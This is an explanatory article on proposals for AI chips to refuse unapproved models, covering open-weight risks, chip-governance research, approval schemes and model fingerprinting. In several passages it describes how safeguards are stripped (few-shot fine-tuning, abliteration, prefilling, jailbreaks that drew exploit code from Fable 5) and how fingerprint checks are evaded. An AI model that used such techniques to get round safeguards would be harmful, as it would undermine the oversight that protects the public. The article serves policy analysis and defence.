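# Hardware-level refusal of AI models: could chips that run only approved models make open-weight AI safer?

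## Open-weight models, AI chips and the proposal that chips refuse unapproved models

Hardware-level refusal is a proposed safeguard for AI models that anyone can download. An AI chip, or the software that drives it, would check each model for a valid approval before running it and halt if it found none. Most of AI companies' safety measures run on their own servers. A downloaded model can run without those servers, but every copy still needs a chip. So far the idea exists as a forum post, a proof of concept by the post's author, and older, related ideas in research on governing AI through hardware.

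### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A trained AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model, known as inference, consists mostly of multiplying matrices. This arithmetic needs direct access to the weights, the input and the output, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in a paper on confidential inference. Whoever controls the machine therefore normally controls all three.

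The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet through an API, an interface for programs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, since their training data and training code stay private. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models and a major publisher of open weights. A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them afterwards.

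A developer who releases a model's weights can't make users run its safety filters. A company that serves a closed model often runs a separate program that checks each prompt and answer and blocks whatever it classes as dangerous. A developer can publish the same filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

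Account monitoring also stops working once a model's weights are released, because it depends on the traffic passing through one place. An API provider can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. The developer can't read logs from a copy running on somebody else's server.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

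A downloaded model retains the effects of its training, including its training to refuse harmful requests, but this refusal training is easy to undo. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid it, and an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Once a skilled team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the modified model, people without that skill can download it. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards already exist. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, though a user can still give the model the missing information at run time.

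Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by Far.ai, a nonprofit, that turned up hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. These prompts defeat a model's safeguards across all kinds of requests, but xAI and Google can patch the vulnerabilities.

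All this matters more because open-weight models can be highly capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged Z.AI's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 in overall capabilities and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in cyber capabilities. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits. Some misuse of open weights is already routine. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). MacCarthy (2026) observes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's new voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

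People publish and use open weights for good reasons, and a safeguard that ignored those reasons would not last long. Some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters. Organisations with sensitive data can run an open-weight model without sending the data anywhere. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

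### One request through a cloud host

Suppose a company rents GPUs from a cloud host to offer an open-weight model to its customers. Before they can use the model, it has to be loaded from a file onto the chips, and somebody could stop it at each stage of that process.

1. The company copies the weights file from a public repository to the host's storage. The repository could take the file down, and the host could scan its disks for it.
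2. The host starts a virtual machine, a rented share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The host can always decline. That holds even under confidential computing, a set-up that hides the customer's data from the host: NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves the operator able to refuse to launch the machine. The operator just cannot see which model it is turning away.
3. The serving software, the program that manages the model and queues requests, opens the file and reads its layout. A check here would be easy to write, because the whole file is in view. It would be about as easy to delete, because the customer picks the software and can usually edit it.
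4. The serving software asks the driver to reserve memory on the GPU and copy in the tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. The driver could demand a certificate before it copies anything. By this stage, though, the model has become a series of number blocks that need not carry a name.
5. The firmware starts the chip and handles commands from the driver. It could reject a driver or a command that lacks a valid signature, and on a well-designed chip the customer cannot replace the firmware without the vendor's secret key.
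6. The GPU does the multiplication. A circuit could keep it idle until a licence arrives, but at this level a chatbot's arithmetic looks a lot like any other heavy computation.

The first prompt arrives only after the weights are loaded. It passes through the serving software and the driver to the GPU, and the answer returns the same way. The weights stay in the GPU's memory throughout, so loading them once may be enough for many thousands of prompts.

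A model-approval check at loading therefore tests the model once and does not examine prompts. Of the lost safeguards, it could partly restore withdrawal: if an authority cancelled an approval, the model would no longer load on any chip that enforced the rule and had received the update. By itself, the check would not restore filtering or account monitoring. If a user tricked an approved model into giving a harmful answer, the chip would still compute it.

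### The 2026 proposal

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post from mid-2026, makes the proposal in its plainest form. A GPU would not load a model's tensors unless the model came with a certificate of compliance with some safety standard. The post lists the existing layers of protection around models: preferences trained into the weights, screening of inputs and outputs, monitoring across a conversation and, more recently, government review. Monitoring is how Anthropic caught a cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, the first that anyone had reported, but the post notes that open-weight models mostly run without it. The post proposes a check in the GPU because GPUs are scarce and frontier models of every kind run on them.

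The proposal draws an analogy with HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A website that uses HTTPS presents a certificate, a small file digitally signed by an organization called a certificate authority. The visitor's browser verifies the signature and shows a warning if something is wrong. Model publishers would obtain certificates to get access to computing power, much as websites obtain them to get the public's attention.

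The comparison with web certificates explains the mechanics well enough, but it is less accurate about what gets certified. A web certificate ties a cryptographic key to a web address, and a machine can verify that link automatically. A fraudulent shop can hold a valid certificate. The author describes the certificate as evidence that a site handles data safely, which is generous, and concedes that nobody has worked out how to establish reliably that a model is safe.

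The analogy also leaves out a conflict of interest. A browser checks certificates to protect its user from impostors, while a GPU would check models against its user's wishes, at least in the cases that matter. The proposal is therefore more like the iPhone, where Apple's chips block software that Apple has not signed, a comparison one reader made in the comments.

The author suggests certifying a model's integrity to avoid the problem of judging its safety. If developers generally release models with decent safeguards, the chip only has to confirm that a file is the one the developer published and refuse to run altered versions. This rightly targets copies that spread after one team has removed the safeguards. But it also blocks every harmless derivative, and the author asks how researchers and hobbyists would run their own fine-tuned models. As a concession, the author suggests applying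 the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level that Anthropic's safety policy reserves for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. However, if a file has no certificate, something has to determine whether it contains a powerful model before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

The author would ideally place the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software layer for GPU programs, and thinks it could be as simple as adding a feature to the next version. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so buyers of new hardware would get the check automatically. People could still run a large model on a cluster of older GPUs, but less efficiently and at higher cost. Because CUDA is closed-source, the author built a proof of concept on SEV-SNP, AMD's trusted execution environment. SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's server processors,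 not its GPUs, so the prototype is weak evidence about what a GPU vendor could build.

The author says in the comments that the post contains little engineering because the biggest unanswered questions seemed to be about economic incentives and industry consensus more than technical possibility. Nvidia grew because demand for GPUs grew, and the post gives no reason why the company would restrict what its customers can run. Nvidia and 24 other companies also signed a letter on open weights in July 2026, while the US government was considering a ban on Chinese models (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The author is probably right that incentives are hard but too relaxed about the engineering, since an agreement between companies would not make an altered model easier to recognise from blocks of numbers.

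### Earlier plans to govern AI through chips

Researchers had proposed using chips to control AI several years before the post, mostly for other purposes. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to verify that nobody was training a large model in breach of agreed rules. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in a chip's memory, and inspectors would later compare the snapshots with the developer's records of the training run. The method suits training because a large run uses hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so inspectors can examine a random sample of chips and still have a high chance of catching a large violation.

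Shavit's proposal deliberately excludes finished models. People can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs, so exhaustive enforcement in hardware would mean policing how citizens use their own computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". How much this objection applies to the 2026 proposal depends on where the check applies. CUDA runs on gaming cards as well as data-centre chips, so a check inside it would cover private machines unless Nvidia exempted them. A check limited to cloud hosts would mostly avoid the objection, but it would miss models that people run at home.

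A few months after Shavit's paper, the forum writer porby (2023) noted in *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* that Nvidia already used driver licensing to steer data-centre customers towards its more expensive products. porby proposed giving a regulator similar control, so that data-centre chips would stop working unless they periodically received a signal of permission.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed a similar mechanism for export control. A security module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and it had a valid operating licence, where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and a smuggled chip would stop working. CNAS cited the iPhone as proof that chips can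 already block unauthorised applications, and said the mechanism could later be used for rules on model deployment. But the licence is tied to a chip and its owner and contains no information about which model the owner runs.

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) sketched a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip that would enforce whatever rules governments agreed on. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in a longer report the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Most of the memo's sample rules concern training. They would cap computation or data, or require a licence for computations of a certain size. Another rule would require encrypting weights so that only specified devices can use them, which is closer to the 2026 proposal.

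Refusal of particular workloads appeared in the research literature the following year. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists, as one possible use, a rule that a model may run only with particular safeguards in place. Such a rule would partly restore the filters that are lost when a model is released openly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "workload approval", in which a verifier approves each job in advance and chips work only with a valid signature. It warns that the verifier may struggle to approve jobs without substantial access to the algorithms involved.

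Enforcement is harder when the target is finished models rather than training runs. An illegal training run needs a large number of chips at once, so a system that misses some of them can still detect it. But a finished model is a file that is easy to copy, and a single group of chips outside the system is enough to run it.

Perfect enforcement is therefore the wrong standard, and the post's author proposes the check only as one more precaution. Casper and colleagues likewise say that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim of tamper-resistant training is to make that onerous. Hardware-level refusal would be a meaningful safeguard if it prevented a useful share of serious misuse without placing more of a burden on those who must adopt it than they would accept. That share depends on how many dangerous users need chips that enforce the rule. Tse and colleagues give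 some grounds for hope, since the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. But they also conclude that the risk from those models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who are best placed to get around a check. The burden would fall on chip vendors, cloud hosts and everyone who runs a harmless derivative.

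## What an approval would certify, and who would issue it

An approval is a signed statement about a model, so its value depends on the statement. The 2026 forum post starts with a certificate of safety, falls back on an integrity check, and then suggests a waiver for weaker models. These are three different claims:

- *Integrity:* the file is the developer's own release, unaltered.
- *Safety:* somebody has tested the model for dangerous capabilities and for alignment (whether it acts as its developers and users intend) and found the results acceptable.
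- *Exemption:* the model falls below some threshold of capability, so it does not need an approval.

Integrity is by far the easiest to establish. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check a copy against the signature, and an altered copy has a negligible chance of passing. But a valid signature doesn't show what the model can do. A safety approval does address that, but it can only reflect what testers got the model to do in the time they had. An exemption means only that the model is probably too weak to do much harm even at its worst, and that depends on where someone sets the threshold.

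### How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

The argument for certifying integrity is that altered copies of a model are much more dangerous than the originals. There is good evidence that altered copies are easy to make. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten hostile training examples compromised a model's safety training, for under $0.20 in fees to OpenAI. It also cites the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which concluded in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes would be enough.

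In the most systematic test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. This limit matters because careless fine-tuning can make a model comply with every request but lose most of its knowledge. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

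Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial, where 64 harmful examples raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters to 0.93. These figures come from a search for the best result, so an attacker who made only one attempt would often do worse, but one good attempt is enough if the attacker uploads the resulting model.

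Researchers have tried to train models that resist tampering, so far with little success. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three models:

- Four of the methods left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model, on both of the models with ordinary safety training.
- Two others destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability, and the attacks still largely worked.
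- The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After some tuning, a method called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might help against accidental damage, but a determined attacker can train for longer. Casper and colleagues found that papers often report new defences withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result under outside testing is several hundred.

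*TamperBench* covers only safeguards that teach a model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered dangerous material out of the data for pretraining, the first phase of training. If this works well enough, an integrity check is less necessary because altered copies of the model are less dangerous too.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examines two attacks that, unlike fine-tuning, need no training. Abliteration deletes the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. The paper concludes that current defences improve baseline safety but leave the harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. Prefilling is a particular difficulty for the chip proposal because it doesn't change the weights file the developer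 published.

### Integrity as a stand-in for safety

A chip that enforced integrity would refuse to run the fine-tuned and abliterated copies, which is a benefit. But it would also refuse a medical model that a hospital had fine-tuned on its own notes, and a version compressed to fit a smaller GPU. The hash changes in each case, and the size of the change doesn't show whether it was harmful.

However, Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on innocent data also eroded safeguards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.35 on the harmfulness scale after innocent fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. A certifier would therefore have some reason to test innocent derivatives before approving them, but these figures don't justify treating them the same as malicious ones.

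A more serious problem is that an integrity check does nothing if the original model is dangerous. One of the 21 models, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before any tampering. That model is small and old, but a more worrying case is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with the weights to follow by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models. Still, an integrity approval would have certified it on the day of release. CAISI had already reached a similar conclusion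 about the safeguards of GLM-5.2, so the assumption that original releases have decent safeguards looks weak for the most capable open-weight models, where it matters most.

Someone can also strip the safeguards from a model, publish the result under a new name and sign it. This version would pass an integrity check because the signature is valid and the file is that publisher's unaltered release. The check therefore needs a list of accepted publishers, and it is no longer purely mechanical because whoever keeps the list has to decide whose releases deserve trust.

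### Testing for safety at scale

Safety approvals would let chips run harmless derivatives that would otherwise be blocked, provided somebody tested them. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that users were increasingly publishing their own derivatives. By contrast, CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Any scheme that covered derivatives would need a cheap automated test, which would misjudge some models.

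Suppose that 100 models out of 1,000,000 are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 dangerous models, misses 10, and flags 9,999 harmless ones. Even with these error rates, under 1% of the 10,089 refusals are correct, because dangerous models are so rare in this example.

The authority could improve the ratio by running a second, equally accurate test on every model that the first one flagged. Alternatively, it could exempt weak models and test only the most capable 10,000, on the assumption that all 100 dangerous models are among them.

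| Procedure | Dangerous models refused | Harmless models refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all 1,000,000 models | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A second test on every flagged model | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| One test on the most capable 10,000 | 90 | 99 | 48% |

All of these numbers are invented. The second row is too optimistic because it assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, whereas tests built on similar questions would tend to fail on the same models. The third row assumes that the authority knows which models are capable before testing them. Even so, the exemption probably helps more than any plausible improvement in the test. To get the same 48% by testing every model, the authority would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

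Attackers would also adapt to the approval test. Somebody who has removed a model's safeguards can run a public test at home and keep training until the model passes. Honest publishers can't prepare for a secret test or easily dispute its result. A House Homeland Security Committee report (November 2026) also warns that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

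An approval test should measure what an open-weight model can do without its refusals, since anyone can remove them. NIST notes that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards for much the same reason. By that standard, a highly capable open-weight model would be hard to approve as safe. If chips reliably refused to run tampered copies, the tester could give some weight to the model's safeguards, but only for the share of chips that enforced the rule, and prefilling would still get past the safeguards on those chips.

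### Where to draw the line for an exemption

An exemption could rest on the computation used in training or on measured capability. The EU's AI Act takes the first approach, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate this figure without testing the model, but it is a poor measure for derivatives. As Gomes points out, removing safeguards takes negligible computation, so it falls below any threshold for significant modification. A sensible rule would treat a derivative as being as capable as the original model, but this only works if the chip or the authority can identify the original.

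Capability is the better target, but somebody has to measure it, and open-weight models keep improving. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes UK AISI's estimate that recent open-weight models match the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. A fixed threshold that exempts nearly every open-weight model today could cover many popular ones within a year. Raising the threshold as models improve would keep those models exempt, but would also exempt models the authority had recently considered dangerous.

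### Allowlist or blocklist

An allowlist permits only the models on it, while a blocklist permits every model except those on it. The difference matters most for files that nobody has reviewed, which a blocklist lets run and an allowlist blocks. An allowlist therefore stops a tampered copy as soon as somebody makes it, but it also stops every new harmless derivative.

Blocklists are inexpensive and cause few false refusals, because a model is added only after someone identifies it as bad. But if the list consists of hashes, a user can evade it by changing one number in the model's weights. A blocklist would mostly inconvenience people who download a well-known "uncensored" model and don't know how to change it. That group may be large, but it probably includes few of the skilled attackers behind the worst scenarios.

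A scheme can use an allowlist for models above the capability threshold and a blocklist for all others. This is close to the proposal in the forum post and seems the most defensible version, although a tampered copy of a powerful model might still pass as a weak one.

### What governments tested in 2026

Governments did a fair amount of testing in 2026, nearly all of it on a few frontier models. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, adding to earlier partnerships. On 2 June President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and authorised the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to designate a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for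 up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An earlier draft reportedly required a 90-day review, but the White House pulled it after industry leaders objected, according to Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*.

Officials had worked out the details of the voluntary framework by August but did not plan to publish them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A chip could easily enforce a secret list of models, but a developer who doesn't know the threshold can't tell in advance whether a new model needs approval.

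The closest thing to a government approval of a particular model came in June, after the model's release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

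Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

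This episode is a poor precedent for approving weights files. During the review, the government cleared one version, Mythos 5, for a set of US organisations on 26 June, while the other, Fable 5, stayed off for everyone until July. The government could not have treated them differently through an approval of the underlying model, because the difference depended on the safeguards and on who had access. The fix was also a filter that Anthropic could run on every request, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

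### Who could issue approvals

Developers are well placed to issue integrity approvals, since they know what they released and already have the file. But they are a bad choice to issue safety approvals for their own models, because they want people to use those models. They also have little incentive to review thousands of derivatives made by strangers.

Private certifiers could take on more of the work. The web certificates in the forum post's analogy come from many competing authorities, which works because the check is cheap and mostly automatic. A safety certifier would need computing power and experts in cyberattacks and biology. If applicants paid the fees, they could choose the most lenient certifier. A chip vendor could stop accepting approvals from a certifier that was too lenient, much as browser makers drop unreliable certificate authorities, but it would need a way to detect the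 leniency.

Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI are better placed to judge the most dangerous capabilities, partly because they can draw on classified knowledge. The main disadvantage of using them is that approval could become a tool of trade policy. A government considering a ban on Chinese models could get much the same result by never approving any, without having to show they were unsafe.

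Several authorities could issue approvals, but the results would depend heavily on how many approvals a model needs. Consider three authorities that each have the error rates in the earlier example and make mistakes independently. If any one approval is enough, about 27 of the 100 dangerous models get through, compared with 10 under a single authority. If a model needs all three, almost no dangerous models get through, but the authorities refuse about 29,700 harmless ones. If it needs two of the three, about 3 dangerous models get through and the authorities refuse about 300 harmless ones, both fewer than under a single authority. The actual gain would be smaller because real authorities would use overlapping tests and miss some of the same problems. Two of the three might also be governments that disagree, for reasons unrelated to safety, about which models are acceptable.

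It would probably work best for developers to sign their releases and for government institutes to test the few dozen most capable base models. Anthropic favours a similar approach to testing, which would be mandatory for sufficiently capable models but not for weaker ones. This leaves no obvious body to approve derivatives of the most capable models. Private certifiers could do it, but many hobbyists wouldn't pay their fees.

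### Revocation, appeal and liability

An authority will sometimes need to revoke a model's approval. It could publish a list of revoked approvals, but this works only on chips that receive the list. Or it could issue approvals that expire after, say, 30 days unless it renews them. Expiry also works on chips that never update, provided they have a reliable clock, but if the authority goes offline or loses its funding, every approved model stops loading once its approval expires. The authority would also need a rule for models fine-tuned from a revoked base model. If they still have the flaw that led to the revocation, leaving them approved makes little sense, but revoking them could shut down thousands of services whose operators did nothing wrong.

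The Fable 5 case suggests that revocation could happen quickly and on disputed evidence. The order took effect at once, and the controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic argues that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It proposes a scale based on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would be useful for revocation generally, because withdrawing an approval achieves little if weaker, exempt models can do the same thing.

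Anthropic could assign staff to negotiate with the Commerce Department, but the publisher of one of the 9,999 wrongly refused models probably couldn't. A fair appeal would need a stated reason for the refusal, a deadline and a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision. The June order provides none of these, and by its own terms creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but it would be much harder to defend if refused models could not run. A classified benchmark also makes appeals harder, because the publisher can't see which test the model failed.

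Liability would affect how strict issuers are. Gomes notes that, under the EU's revised product liability directive, companies that deploy modified models can be liable for defects. An approval scheme would have to settle whether a valid approval protects such a company and whether the issuer bears any of the liability. If issuers pay for harm from models they approved but owe nothing for refusing harmless ones, they will refuse when in doubt. If they pay for neither, private certifiers have little reason to turn away a paying customer. Making issuers cover the costs of successful appeals would discourage them from refusing harmless models, but would also make approving derivatives more expensive.

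## How a chip could recognise which model it is running

A chip that enforces approvals for particular models needs a way to tell which model a customer has loaded. A model reaches a GPU as unlabelled blocks of numbers, along with kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on those numbers. The kernels do little to identify the model, because thousands of models, as well as physics simulations, can use the same matrix-multiplication kernel. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) puts matrix multiplication at over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models.

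A phone's boot loader, the first program that runs when the phone starts, is much easier to check than an AI model. The manufacturer signs a particular sequence of bytes, and the processor reads those bytes from a known place and runs exactly what it has verified. Similarly, a phone app's developer signs a package, and the operating system checks it before installing it. Users rarely have a good reason to alter either.

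The serving software can rearrange a model's weights before they reach the chip. It may join two arrays or convert the numbers to another format. It often splits a large model across several GPUs, so no single chip receives the whole file.

An allowlist also requires a way to tell whether a job is an AI model at all, so that the chip can refuse unapproved models but still run other unapproved jobs, such as weather simulations. Anyone with an unapproved model has a reason to disguise it as another kind of job.

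### Hashes and signatures

Developers can already sign their models with free tools. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced one that works with models of any format and size. Engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project, which is part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

The tool hashes each of the model's files and lists the hashes in a manifest. The developer signs the whole bundle, so one signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. NVIDIA signs models this way just before publishing them in its catalogue. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user can verify a copy by running the tool on the downloaded files and naming the signer they expect. The tool recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and reports a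 pass or a failure.

The tool protects users from tampered downloads. It was not designed to stop them from running unsigned models, which they can do by skipping the check.

A driver could make the check compulsory, but it receives tensors rather than files, so it would need a different manifest. The developer could sign a hash for each tensor in an agreed layout, and the serving software would have to load the tensors in that layout. A host that wanted to comply could probably do this, but it would have less freedom to optimise how the model runs.

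### What quantisation does to an exact match

Ordinary changes to a model, such as quantisation, can break an exact match. Suppose four neighbouring weights are 0.12, −0.31, 0.70 and −0.04, each stored in 16 bits. A simple 4-bit scheme stores one shared scale for the group, here 0.1, and rounds each weight to a whole multiple of it. The file then contains 1, −3, 7 and 0, which the GPU turns back into 0.1, −0.3, 0.7 and 0. Three of the four weights have changed, but the errors are small and partly cancel out when the GPU adds up thousands of products.

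Storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 16 GB to a little over 4 GB and lets it run on a much cheaper GPU. The compressed model usually behaves much as it did before, but its file is completely different, so a chip that required an exact match with an approved file would refuse it.

The developer could also sign a 4-bit version. This would work for popular formats, but there are many ways to quantise a model, which differ in how many weights share a scale, how they round, and which sample text they use to limit the loss of accuracy. A certifier could accept a user's version by repeating the conversion from the approved original and checking that the results match bit for bit, provided the user disclosed the settings and the software gave the same output every time. This would take less work than testing the model again, but the user would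 have to be willing to cooperate.

The alternative is a loose match, which accepts copies similar enough to an approved model. It will sometimes be wrong, so its value depends on its error rates.

### Fingerprints from weights and behaviour

A model fingerprint is a set of measurements that should stay similar when somebody modifies a model and differ between unrelated models. Researchers mostly develop fingerprints to help developers prove that somebody has copied their work. The simplest kind compares two models' weights directly, but this fails on many quantised copies because their weights are stored in an incompatible form.

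In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead recorded each model's internal state after every layer as it processed 200 test sentences. They calculated how strongly each layer changed the state, how that change differed from the previous layer's, and how far the state had moved from its starting point. They then compared these measurements between models and treated a similarity of 0.5 or more as a sign of shared origin.

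They tested their method and five older ones on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. Their method classified every pair correctly. Of the older methods, the two based on weights rejected every unrelated pair but missed 6% to 8% of the related ones, and one of the two couldn't handle the quantised models. The other three found every related pair but rejected only 0%, 2.1% and 28.6% of the unrelated ones. A higher threshold would have helped those three, but in at least one of them the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlapped. Models trained on similar data tend to develop similar internal states even if neither derives from the other.

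A perfect score on 672 unrelated pairs is encouraging, but the true rate of false matches could still be 0.1%, for example. At that rate, if a checker compared each new model with 1,000 approved ones and the errors were independent, about 63% of unrelated models would match at least one of them.

The new fingerprint also changed little when the researchers modified models. Similarity averaged 0.88 after quantisation and stayed above 0.99 for a model trained on a further 700 billion tokens (word fragments). This is very useful to a developer looking for stolen models, but it is a serious problem for an approval check, because that much training can change a model's behaviour completely and the retrained model would still match the approved one.

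Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, used a measurement closer to what an approval check requires. Their fingerprint is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, which reflects how the model refuses. It identified the correct family out of six for all 76 derivatives tested. The table applies three possible rules to their similarity scores. They suggested the 0.2 threshold for rejecting unrelated models, while the 0.6 threshold is illustrative.

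| Copy | Similarity to the original | Exact hash | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.97–0.99 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Fine-tuned | 0.68–0.93 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Merged with another model | 0.67–0.79 | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Safeguards stripped | About 0.5 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Pruned (some weights removed) | About 0.3 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
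| Unrelated model | Below 0.1 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

A threshold of 0.6 accepts most harmless derivatives and refuses the stripped copies, but Xu and Sheng tested only two such copies. They did not test whether someone could remove the safeguards while keeping the score high. Pruning a model can also be a legitimate way to save memory.

Tang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their method and trained a model to evade it. The attacker succeeded on test sentences of their own choosing, but similarity on the defender's secret sentences stayed above 0.5, and stronger attempts damaged the model. The defence therefore depends on keeping those sentences secret, which would be difficult if every driver or chip had to carry them. Fingerprints that a verifier checks only by questioning a model over an API have been much less robust. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*,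 Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely defeated eight of the ten they examined while keeping the models useful.

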